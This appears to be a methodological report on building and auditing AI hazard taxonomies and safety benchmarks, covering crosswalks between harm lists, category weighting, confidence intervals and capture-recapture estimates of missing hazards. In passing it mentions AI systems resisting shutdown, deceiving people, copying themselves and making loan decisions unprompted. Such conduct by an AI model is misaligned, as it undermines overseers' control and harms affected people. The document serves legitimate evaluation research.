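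People who try to remove an unmarked default can still leave it in place. Krasnodębska and colleagues propose a common taxonomy whose 17 subcategories include "Cultural & Region-Specific Sensitivity", which covers content that is offensive or inappropriate in a particular culture or region, even if people elsewhere don't consider it harmful. The category is useful, but it could encourage testers to assume that culture doesn't matter in the other 16. For instance, unverified medical advice has its own subcategory, but whether a remedy is dangerous can depend on which plants grow nearby and how far away the hospital is.

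## Comparing the taxonomy with other lists of AI harms

The most direct way to find gaps left by the encyclopedia is to compare the finished taxonomy with lists of AI harms that other people made from other sources. In this comparison, called a crosswalk, the builder looks for a match in the taxonomy for each hazard on another list. If a hazard has no match, the builder can add it or explain why it is out of scope.

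### Making a crosswalk

The table needs one row for each category on the reference list, with the taxonomy's matching categories beside it. If the rows are the taxonomy's own categories instead, any hazard missing from the taxonomy will also be missing from the table. A second table organized that way is still useful, because it shows which hazards the encyclopedia contributed.

People have to match categories by their descriptions, since names can mislead. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens.

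The builder also has to define what counts as a match. A match is full if the taxonomy includes everything in the reference category's description, and partial if it includes only some of it. For example, Slattery and colleagues put cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in a single category. A taxonomy that includes nerve gas but not computer hacking would match it only partially.

Two people should code every row separately and report how often they agreed before they discussed their differences. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, did this when they compared a list of harms from Reddit posts with the 24 categories of Slattery's team. The two coders gave the same answer for 21 of the 24, or 87.5%. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

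κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rowe and colleagues report 0.79, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 40% agreement.

After discussion, the two coders agreed on 13 full matches, eight partial matches and three categories with no match. Coverage is 54% if only full matches count, 71% if each partial match counts half, and 88% if partial matches count fully. A taxonomy's builder could publish only the highest percentage, so readers need all three counts and the table itself.

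### Choosing the reference lists

Every list of harms reflects what its makers were able to notice, so someone building a taxonomy should compare it with lists from different kinds of sources.

Expert working groups at MLCommons produced the AILuminate taxonomy. Its twelve categories are violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, hate, privacy, intellectual property, defamation, sexual content and specialized advice. They all concern what a chatbot might say in reply to one prompt, because that is what AILuminate tests. An AI agent that deletes a clinic's only copy of its records doesn't fit any of them. The list is good for checking whether a taxonomy covers standard chatbot hazards, but a taxonomy could include all twelve categories and still cover only a narrow range of AI risks.

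Government rules and company policies give a much more detailed list. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 5,694 prompts. Its taxonomy is based on eight sets of government rules from the European Union, the United States and China, and on 16 policies from nine AI companies. It has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories.

One of the 45 third-level categories is automated decision-making. In an example prompt, a bank asks a chatbot to decide whether a client with a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000 should get a $50,000 loan. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models and found that most of them made such decisions without warning against using them in practice. Someone looking for hazards under "Loans" in an encyclopedia might think of loan sharks and fraud but miss an ordinary bank using a chatbot this way.

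Zeng and colleagues also matched three earlier benchmarks to their 45 categories. HarmBench covered 12 (27%), HEx-PHI 23 (51%) and SALAD-Bench 32 (71%). None of the three included automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity or deterring people from taking part in democracy. Zeng and colleagues had an interest in finding gaps because they were introducing a rival benchmark, but they name the missing categories, so anyone can check them.

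SALAD-Bench had the highest coverage because it merges eight older benchmarks. It still lacked 13 of the 45 categories, since merging can't add a hazard that none of the originals tested. The common taxonomy that Krasnodębska and colleagues propose for reconciling safety datasets has the same limit, but it is worth including as a reference list because it has a category for cultural and regional sensitivity, which someone building a taxonomy from an English encyclopedia could easily miss.

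Legal lists leave out whatever no lawmaker or company has yet forbidden. The taxonomy behind AIR-Bench has hundreds of categories, but when Slattery and colleagues sorted it into their own 24 categories, it covered only 11 of them. It covered none of the categories for failures of the AI system itself, such as pursuing goals that conflict with its users' goals.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The broadest reference list is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues compiled from other people's lists. Their searches found 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened the most promising ones with the help of software that learned from their decisions, and 43 documents met the criteria. Suggestions from experts added another 31. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from these 74 documents, copied in their original wording. The database doesn't record likelihood or severity, so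 most of these "risks" are hazards or harms.

To sort them, the team began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. They tried to place a sample of risks in it, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated the process. The result has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
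- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains contain 24 subdomains. The team could classify 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87%). The others lacked enough detail or didn't fit the team's definition of a risk.

Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by cause, asking whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. They attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people, and placed 62% after release and 13% before it. These three questions are facets that a taxonomy builder can apply to any encyclopedia heading. Under "Poisons", for example, the builder could list a user planning a murder (intentional harm by a human) and a chatbot that says bleach and vinegar are safe to mix (unintentional harm by an AI system).

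No document covered all 24 subdomains. The average was eight, and the range was one to 20. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the documents, but risks from several AI systems interacting appeared in only 7%, and the welfare of AI systems in 3% (two documents). The average overstates how much was overlooked, because some documents were never meant to be broad. For example, one that covered a single subdomain is about harm to animals.

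An encyclopedia's headings are unlikely to suggest multi-agent risks, for example. Slattery and colleagues cite an experiment with driving models that had learned either American or Indian customs for making way for emergency vehicles. Each model followed its own custom for clearing a path, but together they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. Someone who reads an article on ambulances might think of a self-driving car that fails to stop, but probably not of two cars that block traffic because each correctly follows a different custom.

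The repository has been incomplete before. After three rounds of revision, the team had 23 subdomains and considered the taxonomy complete for the risks collected by then. The 24th, multi-agent risks, came later. Someone who had checked their own taxonomy against the earlier version would not have noticed if it lacked multi-agent risks.

The coding is also uncertain, because one reviewer coded each risk and chose the single most relevant subdomain. The taxonomy behind AIR-Bench has a category called "Mis/disinformation", but the repository's table doesn't list that taxonomy as covering misinformation, presumably because the reviewer filed the category under deliberate disinformation. AILuminate and the 2024 MLCommons trial have very similar taxonomies, but the table gives each six subdomains, of which only four are the same. A builder should therefore make a new crosswalk rather than rely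 on the repository's table to show what an older taxonomy covers.

### Harms that users report

Most of the lists so far come from experts, but Rowe and colleagues started from complaints. They collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on 1,000 Reddit forums, and used a language model to pick out those about AI harms. The model picked 575,000, but in a manual check about 70% of its picks were about AI harms, so the true number is probably nearer 400,000.

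The model then summarized each post and extracted short descriptions of the problems, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement". It merged 1.6 million of these descriptions into 43,000 and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing taxonomy to follow at this stage. The computing cost about $3,500, low enough to repeat the process every few months.

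The three MIT subdomains without a match were concentration of power, environmental harm and AI welfare. Rowe and colleagues found some posts on them, but too few to justify a subcategory. They conclude that their method reliably finds the well-documented harms of people's interactions with AI. That conclusion holds only if those harms exclude much of what experts worry about, since 41% of the frameworks in the MIT repository include concentration of power and 38% include environmental harm. The match for cyberattacks and weapons was only partial because the Reddit list doesn't mention weapons.

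Because the model dropped the less common descriptions, the final list leaves out severe hazards that few users have encountered but includes minor problems that many complain about. User frustration is the most common of the 12 categories, applying to 45% of the posts, and another category covers crashes and outages. Anyone using this list to measure safety coverage should first decide which categories count as harm.

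Despite these limits, Rowe and colleagues found harms in the Reddit posts that they could not find in the MIT repository. Delivery drivers described pay algorithms they could neither predict nor understand. Employees complained that managers had imposed AI tools and left them to deal with the mistakes. Others discovered that companies were training models on their data without permission.

About 8,500 posts (1.5%) expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. One user wrote of a lost model, "My grief lives in a little corner of my heart".

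The immediate cause of this grief is a company's decision to withdraw the model, although the MIT repository arguably covers the grief under overreliance, a subdomain that mentions emotional dependence. A tester who reads "overreliance" would probably write prompts from a lonely user who talks to a chatbot all night. The tester would be less likely to check how the chatbot answers a user who has just learned that it will be shut down next week. The Reddit list makes the hazard specific enough to test.

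### A worked crosswalk

RAG-Safety-Bench draws its questions from Wikipedia articles, so its taxonomy is a convenient test case. The crosswalk below compares the six groups that contain the benchmark's 20 subcategories with the MIT subdomains. It is this report's own interpretation and was coded only once.

Under the strict rule, a subdomain counts only if the benchmark's questions directly test a harm in its description. The loose rule also counts a subdomain if a dangerous answer would give indirect evidence about it. All matches counted under either rule are partial.

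| MIT domain | Subdomains | Strict rule | Loose rule | Matching groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 2 | 2 | Hate, violent crimes, sex-related crimes, self-harm |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Misinformation | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 2 | 2 | Indiscriminate weapons, violent crimes, nonviolent crimes |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 | 0 | 1 | Self-harm (loose rule only) |
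| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 0 | 0 | None |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 0 | 1 | Indiscriminate weapons (loose rule only) |
| Total | 24 | 4 | 6 | |

The best match is the subdomain for toxic content, which includes hate speech, violence and illegal acts. The match is only partial, because the subdomain also includes profanity and pornography.

The two rules disagree about weapons and self-harm. A chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas shows a dangerous capability, which is one of the MIT subdomains for AI system safety. But that subdomain is mainly about what a system could do with such abilities, including deceiving people and copying itself. A question about nerve gas doesn't test any of that. A suicidal user who follows a chatbot's advice is relying on it too much, but the benchmark doesn't test how that reliance develops. The strict rule therefore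 leaves five of the seven domains empty, while the loose rule leaves three empty.

A crosswalk for publication should go through the 20 subcategories one at a time, with a second coder. This could add a match or two. For example, if the nonviolent crimes include identity theft, a coder might count the privacy subdomain as partly covered.

The rows are empty for different reasons, and the builder should record the reason beside each one. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left privacy out deliberately. Misinformation is empty because their questions ask for information that is harmful when correct, whereas the bleach reply is dangerous because it is false. Prompts can't test most of the socioeconomic and environmental subdomains, since a chatbot's answers won't show how much water its data centre uses. The builder should list the rows that prompts can't test in a statement of scope, and write new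 test items for any that were forgotten.

The definition of harm used here does not cover the welfare of AI systems, so the builder can leave that topic out and explain why in a sentence.

RAG-Safety-Bench took its hazards from AILuminate, so these gaps aren't evidence that Wikipedia is a poor source. Wikipedia has articles on technological unemployment and AI alignment, and a taxonomy that took its hazards from Wikipedia itself could fill some rows in the last two domains.

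Coverage of the MIT list also doesn't measure an encyclopedia's greatest strength, which is its supply of specific hazards. The earlier examples, the poisonous yam and the dish containing pork, both fall under one subdomain, "False or misleading information". Adding a hundred more like them would make the taxonomy much better without changing its coverage of the 24 subdomains. The builder should therefore use a broad list such as MIT's to look for empty areas, and a detailed one such as AIR-Bench's 314 categories to look for gaps within each area. The table in the opposite direction would show the yam and the pork as hazards that the encyclopedia added.

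### Why agreement between lists can mislead

A taxonomy that matched all these lists could still be incomplete, because the lists borrow from one another and are likely to share some gaps.

The MIT repository's first six domains correspond to the six areas of Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy. Three papers by Weidinger and colleagues are among the repository's 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues found that these papers cover 13, 13 and 15 of the 24 subdomains, compared with an average of eight. The papers are broad, but they also helped to shape the list used to measure their coverage. The 74 documents also include both MLCommons taxonomies and the one behind AIR-Bench. According to Zeng and colleagues, HarmBench and HEx-PHI also drew on company policies, so they partly share a source with the taxonomy that the team compared them with.

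The Reddit list is the most independent of the five, but it isn't completely independent. Google's Gemini model named and arranged the list's categories, and its training data probably included many taxonomies of AI harms. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't examine the biases the model inherited from that data the way researchers can examine their own.

Suppose each of three lists misses 30 out of 100 hazards. If they miss hazards independently, about 3 hazards (0.3³ × 100) will be missing from all three. If two of the lists are copies of the third, all three will miss the same 30. The copies would also agree perfectly, so they would look more reliable than the independent lists.

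Language is another shared limit. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. Eleven of the 74 documents have a corresponding author in China, but a hazard described only in Chinese could not enter the database. Slattery and colleagues also excluded frameworks for a single industry or place, so a detailed list of AI dangers in hospitals would not have qualified. Rowe and colleagues did not systematically check how well their method works in other languages, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. AIR-Bench's Chinese regulations broaden the coverage a little, but they reflect only what one more government has chosen to regulate.

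A single hazard that appears on another list but not in the taxonomy shows that the taxonomy is incomplete, even if the lists are related. Agreement between the lists is much weaker evidence that it is complete, and its value depends on how independent the lists are. The same limitation applies to capture-recapture, a statistical method that uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many items they all missed.

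Before counting how many lists agree, a taxonomy builder should work out which lists were based on others and count closely related ones as one. It would then help to add a source that doesn't draw on those lists, such as a Brazilian poison centre's records of people who had followed a chatbot's advice. Even a few such cases could reveal more than another taxonomy by people who had read the existing ones.

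## Checking whether the test items are balanced

A category gets the same credit in a crosswalk whether it contains five test items or five hundred. To check the balance, the builder has to count the items in each category and compare the counts with a weighting chosen in advance.

### Too many explosives

Indira Saravanan and Fraser wanted at least 20 questions for each of the 20 subcategories in RAG-Safety-Bench. The 987 questions they got from Wikipedia are spread very unevenly. Explosives account for 304 of them (31%), cyber-attacks for 135 and chemical weapons for 76, but biological weapons account for only eight and radiological weapons for seven.

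These counts reflect how much usable material Claude found in Wikipedia, so they don't mean that explosives matter 38 times as much as biological weapons. A subcategory may even be small because its subject is so dangerous that experts avoid publishing details.

Suppose a model fails on 60% of the explosives questions and 10% of the rest. Its failure rate on the full set is

(0.6 × 304 + 0.1 × 683) / 987 ≈ 25%.

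For their own experiments, Indira Saravanan and Fraser cut the set to 346 questions, with at most 20 per subcategory. Explosives make up only 6% of this version, and the same model now scores

(0.6 × 20 + 0.1 × 326) / 346 ≈ 13%.

The first figure makes the model look dangerous in general, and the second almost hides its problem with explosives.

Cutting the large subcategories still leaves seven of the 20 with fewer than 20 questions, including biological weapons, which has five. A model that fails on 60% of those five questions and 10% of the rest has an overall failure rate of about 11%, barely higher than that of a model that fails on 10% throughout.

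The cut also discards 641 questions. A builder could instead keep them all, calculate a failure rate for each subcategory and average the 20 rates. The model with the explosives problem scores 12.5% this way. Keeping every question takes more computing time, but it bases the estimate for explosives on 304 questions instead of 20.

### Equal numbers are also a weighting

Economists face the same problem when they combine many statistics into one score to rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'". A test builder who writes 20 items for every category has decided that all the categories matter equally, and should be ready to defend that decision.

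Equal numbers of questions per subcategory also produce unequal numbers per category when some categories have more subcategories than others. In the smaller version of RAG-Safety-Bench, nonviolent crimes have five subcategories and 96 questions, while hate has two subcategories and 33 questions. Nonviolent crimes count almost three times as much as hate because the taxonomy divides them more finely. A taxonomy built from an encyclopedia may divide a topic more finely only because editors have written more about it.

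A test set can also be balanced by category but not by severity. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) presents a benchmark with 110 questions in each of ten categories, such as drug interactions and deliberate overdose. Its makers rated 82% of the questions critical or high in severity and only 37 of the 1,100 low. This skew was deliberate and suits a test of dangerous requests, but the benchmark provides little evidence about minor errors.

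### Four ways to weight the categories

Weighting by category is the simplest choice. It needs no data beyond the taxonomy, and it stops common hazards from outweighing rare ones. But anyone can change the result by splitting or merging categories.

Weighting by frequency estimates how often real users get a dangerous answer. It requires a large sample of real conversations, which AI companies have but most outside testers don't. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how chatbots refuse requests, took 68 of its 200 harmful prompts from a public collection of real chats. Of those 68, 46 concerned hate, sexual content or child sexual exploitation, even though the researchers had capped each category. None of the 68 concerned indiscriminate weapons, so a test weighted purely by these chats would leave that category out. The researchers compromised by taking ten prompts for each of 14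 categories and then adding 60 from the real chats.

Severity weights keep rare disasters from being overlooked, but they require experts to rate hazards on a written scale. *SciHazard* rates each question from 1 to 5 and multiplies the rating by a measure of how usable and how new the information in the answer is. A fully harmful answer at level 5 therefore counts five times as much as one at level 1. Such a scale ranks hazards by severity, but an epidemic could easily be more than five times as bad as a minor accident.

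Expected harm comes closest to risk as safety engineers define it. The weight of a category is then

weight ∝ frequency × chance that a dangerous answer leads to harm × severity.

This needs the most data, and the middle term is the hardest to obtain. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the severity of a harm and its likelihood for a particular user on separate seven-point scales. Telling a victim of domestic violence to confront the abuser alone gets the top score for likelihood. These ratings are informed guesses, since nobody has followed the users to see what happened.

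OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines severity and likelihood in one four-level scale. In the paper's summary, an answer is "high" if the worst outcome is severe and "negligible" if harm is extremely unlikely. An answer that could cause severe harm, but is extremely unlikely to, fits both descriptions. A builder who uses expected harm has to decide explicitly how to rate such cases, because they include the worst hazards.

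An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A chatbot fails on 2% of prompts about hate, 10% of those about medicine doses and 50% of those about biological weapons. Of the dangerous prompts that real users send, 80% are about hate, 19.9% about medicine doses and 0.1% about biological weapons. Experts rate the severity of the three subjects at 1, 3 and 5, in that order. For simplicity, the example assumes that every dangerous answer is equally likely to lead to harm.

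| Weighting | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| Equal for each category | 21% |
| Frequency | 4% |
| Severity | 31% |
| Expected harm, with severities 1, 3 and 5 | 6% |
| Expected harm, with severities 1, 3 and 10,000 | 45% |

The last two rows use the same formula and differ only in the assumed severity of a biological attack. More data on users' habits would not settle how severe an attack would be, which is consistent with the OECD handbook's description of weights as value judgements. The handbook describes a method in which experts distribute a budget of points among the items. This works for at most ten to twelve items, so it would suit AILuminate's twelve categories better than RAG-Safety-Bench's 20 subcategories. A sensible default is to weight categories equally, publish at least one alternative weighting, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

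*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average in which each category has some weight can let a good result in one category hide a bad result in another. Take 20 equally weighted categories. Model A fails every prompt about biological weapons and passes everything else, so it scores 95%. Model B passes 90% of the prompts in every category, so it scores 90%. Model A ranks higher, even though it helps anyone who asks about biological weapons. The paper's remedy is to set a limit for each critical category first, and to use the average only to rank the systems that stay within the limits.

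### Counting questions against the EU code of practice

Whole collections of benchmarks can be unbalanced too. The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose models, which names four systemic risks, meaning severe threats on the scale of the whole Union. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compares these risks with 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks.

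| Systemic risk | Count | Share of 194,955 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

The first figure makes the benchmarks' coverage of manipulation look more thorough than it is because of how the researchers matched labels to risks. They had a language model label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tested, using a list of 22 in the code. The code has no mapping from labels to risks, so the researchers made their own. They put hallucination and discriminatory bias under harmful manipulation, and those two labels make up 94% of its count. Only 642 questions got the label for the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

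Most of the hallucination labels came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, because the method treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. An exam question about anatomy could therefore count as a test of harmful manipulation.

The researchers calculated the percentages by counting labels, not questions. The model assigned more than 212,000 labels, and a question can have several, so some questions count more than once. The researchers also counted some labels under two risks. The misalignment label, which covers conflicts with human intentions or values, accounts for 813 of the 844 labels under loss of control and appears again under manipulation. Prandi and colleagues note that most questions with this label test knowledge of ethical theories.

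More than half of the count for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks comes from a label for using capabilities harmfully. Almost all the questions with that label are from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts. Exactly 1,852 of its questions got this label and the same number got the hallucination label, which suggests the model applied both almost automatically. Only 17 questions in the collection got the label for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

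MMLU supplies 59% of all questions, so it dominates any total. Prandi and colleagues therefore also averaged the percentages across the six benchmarks, weighting each equally. The share for harmful use then rises from about 1% to 12%, because the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam count as much as MMLU's 115,700.

Most of these problems inflate the counts, so they don't undermine the main finding that the six benchmarks barely test three of the four risks. But these six are mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning that AI companies like to report, and they don't include safety benchmarks such as HarmBench. The small percentages are evidence about what companies publish, and they don't show that nobody tests whether chatbots will help with nerve gas.

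### What the 2026 pipeline changed

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, started from the risks instead. They chose 19 public benchmarks as evidence for the same four risks, using the MIT repository to link each benchmark to a harm and each harm to a risk. They then removed near-duplicate items and limited how many could come from any one benchmark, so that none could dominate the 1,188 items that remained.

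The dashboard shows a separate score for each risk, and readers can open each score to see the benchmarks behind it. The evidence is still uneven, as Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge. Eleven tests contribute to the score for harmful manipulation, three to cyber offence, and two to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The score for loss of control comes from one test, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether the model wants power or survival. A model's answers may reveal little about whether it would resist being shut down.

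The published overall scores match a plain average of the scores for the four risks. The single test for loss of control therefore counts for a quarter of the overall score, while each manipulation test counts for about 2%. Weighting the four risks equally introduced this imbalance, although limiting the number of items per benchmark fixed a different one.

The pipeline also tests models on each item in several wordings and in a simulated workplace scenario. Readers can choose to see a score based only on the model's worst result on each item instead of its average. Across 18 models, using the worst result lowers scores by 14 to 37 points. Some of the drop is automatic, since the lowest of several scores can't be above their average. Some may also come from faulty rewriting, since a human rater judged that only 83% of a sample of the rewritten items still tested the same harm.

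Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 50 and 36. The worst-case score uses the lowest-scoring wording of each item rather than the lowest-scoring category, so a weak category can still go unnoticed in the overall score.

### Reporting results by category

Builders should publish the failure rate and the number of items for every category beside any overall score. Readers can then apply their own weights and see where a model is weak. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 24% of the ordinary prompts about hate, compared with 20% for Llama 3.3 70B. On sexual content, the larger model did worse, at 41% compared with 26%. Anyone choosing between them needs to know which hazard matters more for the product.

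*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark with seven broad categories, also found that the models' ranking changed from one category to another. On adversarial prompts, "Other" had the highest average rate of unsafe answers, at 24%. A catch-all category with so many failures needs its own breakdown.

Even a category with plenty of items can be poorly tested if the grader has no rule for it. RAG-Safety-Bench uses three automatic graders and counts an answer as unsafe when at least two flag it. One grader, WildGuard, flagged 16.2% of the answers about fraud and scams, while another, ShieldGemma, flagged 0.2%, probably because its four policies cover only dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. In effect, an answer about fraud counted as unsafe only if both of the other graders flagged it. Builders should check a sample of answers by hand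 in every category, especially where the graders' flag rates differ this much.

### How many items a category needs

A failure rate from a few items is only a rough estimate of how often the model would fail on all the similar prompts users might send. Testers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, using a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The textbook formula works badly for small samples. For one failure in five items, it gives a range from −15% to 55%. For no failures, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if the model were certain never to fail.

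Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several formulas on simulated tests and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For an observed failure rate p in n items, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

It gives these results:

| Items in the category | Interval if 20% fail | Interval if none fail |
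|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% to 62% | 0% to 43% |
| 20 | 8% to 42% | 0% to 16% |
| 100 | 13% to 29% | 0% to 4% |

A model that passes all five of RAG-Safety-Bench's questions on biological weapons could still fail four in ten questions on that subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser mention the small number of questions when they report that biological weapons did not follow the pattern of other technical subjects. They collected 100 answers by putting the five questions to five models under four conditions, but the sample is still only five questions, and a sixth might give a very different result.

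Items that resemble one another cause a similar problem. Bowyer and colleagues discuss reading tests with several questions about one passage, where a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. An encyclopedia invites this, because a program can write several questions from each article. If questions come in groups of m, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth about

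n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty questions from four articles, five from each, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about seven. Drawing one question from each of 20 articles would be much better.

A reasonable minimum is 100 varied items for each category that gets its own published result. Twenty are enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to rule one out. For very small categories, the builder should give the raw count, such as "one failure in five", instead of a percentage. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software that does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. Four subcategories in the smaller version of RAG-Safety-Bench have fewer than 15: biological weapons, radiological weapons, sexual assault and hate crimes.

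Critical hazards need more than the minimum number of test items. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1% of prompts, a tester needs about 300 independent items with no failures, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. These figures account only for sampling error, so the true uncertainty is larger if the grader makes mistakes.

The minimum of 100 items applies to each category the builder reports results for. Reporting on 20 categories would take 2,000 items, far fewer than AILuminate's 12,000, but reporting on all 854 bottom-level labels in Opir's taxonomy would take 85,400. If the encyclopedia doesn't have enough material for a category, as with biological weapons, the builder has to get items from experts or other sources, or list the category as not adequately tested.

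## Estimating how many hazards the taxonomy still misses

Checking the balance of a test set will not reveal a missing category, because a missing category has no items to count. To estimate how many hazards are missing, a builder might ask experienced people to judge how complete the taxonomy looks. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgment by removing large parts of a list and asking people how complete the rest looked.

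### Why people overlook missing branches

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe experiments they published in 1978 on a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways something can go wrong into branches. Their tree showed why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches, for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. A seventh branch covered all other problems, like the "other" category in a hazard taxonomy.

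Three groups of students estimated how many of every 100 failed starts each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, and each of the others saw a tree with three branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so anyone who noticed that the ignition system was missing should have counted ignition failures under "other". To calculate how large "other" should have been in the shortened trees, the psychologists added the first group's shares for the missing branches to its share for "other". They repeated the experiment with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

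| Group | Missing branches | People | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw no starting, ignition or mischief branch assigned most of the missing branches' failures to the branches they could see. They blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% in the group with the full tree. The mechanics did somewhat better, but still gave "other" less than half the share it should have had. In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing branches also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

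The correct shares in this comparison come from other people's estimates, not from breakdown records. Seeing a branch named may have led the first group to overrate it, which would make the others' error look larger than it was. The groups of mechanics were also small. But these readers had been told to expect gaps, and most people who review a hazard taxonomy aren't warned.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree: availability (they don't think of the missing causes), ambiguity (they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to) and credibility (they trust that whoever made the tree included everything important). In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not fully adjust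 for the missing branches.

Reviewers should therefore write their own list of hazards before they see the taxonomy. If two people or teams do this separately, they can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed.

### Estimating from two lists

The method is called capture-recapture and comes from ecology. Suppose an ecologist catches 40 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 30 fish includes 20 marked ones. Two thirds of the second catch are marked, so the 40 marked fish are probably about two thirds of the lake's fish, for a total of about 60.

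The same reasoning works for hazards. Team A lists 40 hazards and team B lists 30, with 20 in common. If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared entries, the simplest estimate of the total is n₁n₂/m = 60. Statisticians usually prefer Chapman's version, which corrects a bias in small samples:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 31/21 − 1 ≈ 60.

The teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, or about 84% of the estimated total, so about ten are missing. The uncertainty is large. The standard formula for the variance of this estimate is

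(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/((m + 1)²(m + 2)) ≈ 26,

which gives a 95% interval from 50, the number already found, to about 70. Coverage could therefore be anywhere between 72% and 100%.

The calculation also assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are about equally easy to find. Every entry must be a real hazard, and the teams must recognize when two entries describe the same one. The set of hazards must not change between the two lists.

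### Estimating from rare reports

Builders with a collection of incident reports can use a different kind of estimate, which ecologists developed to count unseen species. Suppose 400 reports of harm from AI systems fall into 50 classes of hazard, with 12 classes appearing only once and 6 appearing exactly twice.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next report will belong to a class not yet seen. Imagine taking out one of the 400 reports and asking whether its class appears among the other 399. It doesn't if the report is the only one in its class, which is true of 12 reports. The estimated probability is therefore

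f₁/n = 12/400 = 3%,

where f₁ is the number of classes seen once and n is the number of reports.

Chao1 estimates the number of classes instead. If a class is expected to appear λ times in a sample this large, the probabilities that it appears zero, one or two times are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Suppose all the rare classes have the same λ. The number of unseen classes is then about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of classes seen twice. The estimated total is

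50 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 62 classes.

Chao1 underestimates the expected number of unseen classes if some rare classes are rarer than others, so its result is best read as "at least about 62".

The two estimates are compatible because one counts classes and the other counts reports. The sample has probably missed at least 12 of 62 classes, but together these account for only about 3% of reports. Each would turn up about once in 400 reports, and a class that rare has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 400. A builder would need about 1,200 more reports to have a 95% chance of seeing any given missed class.

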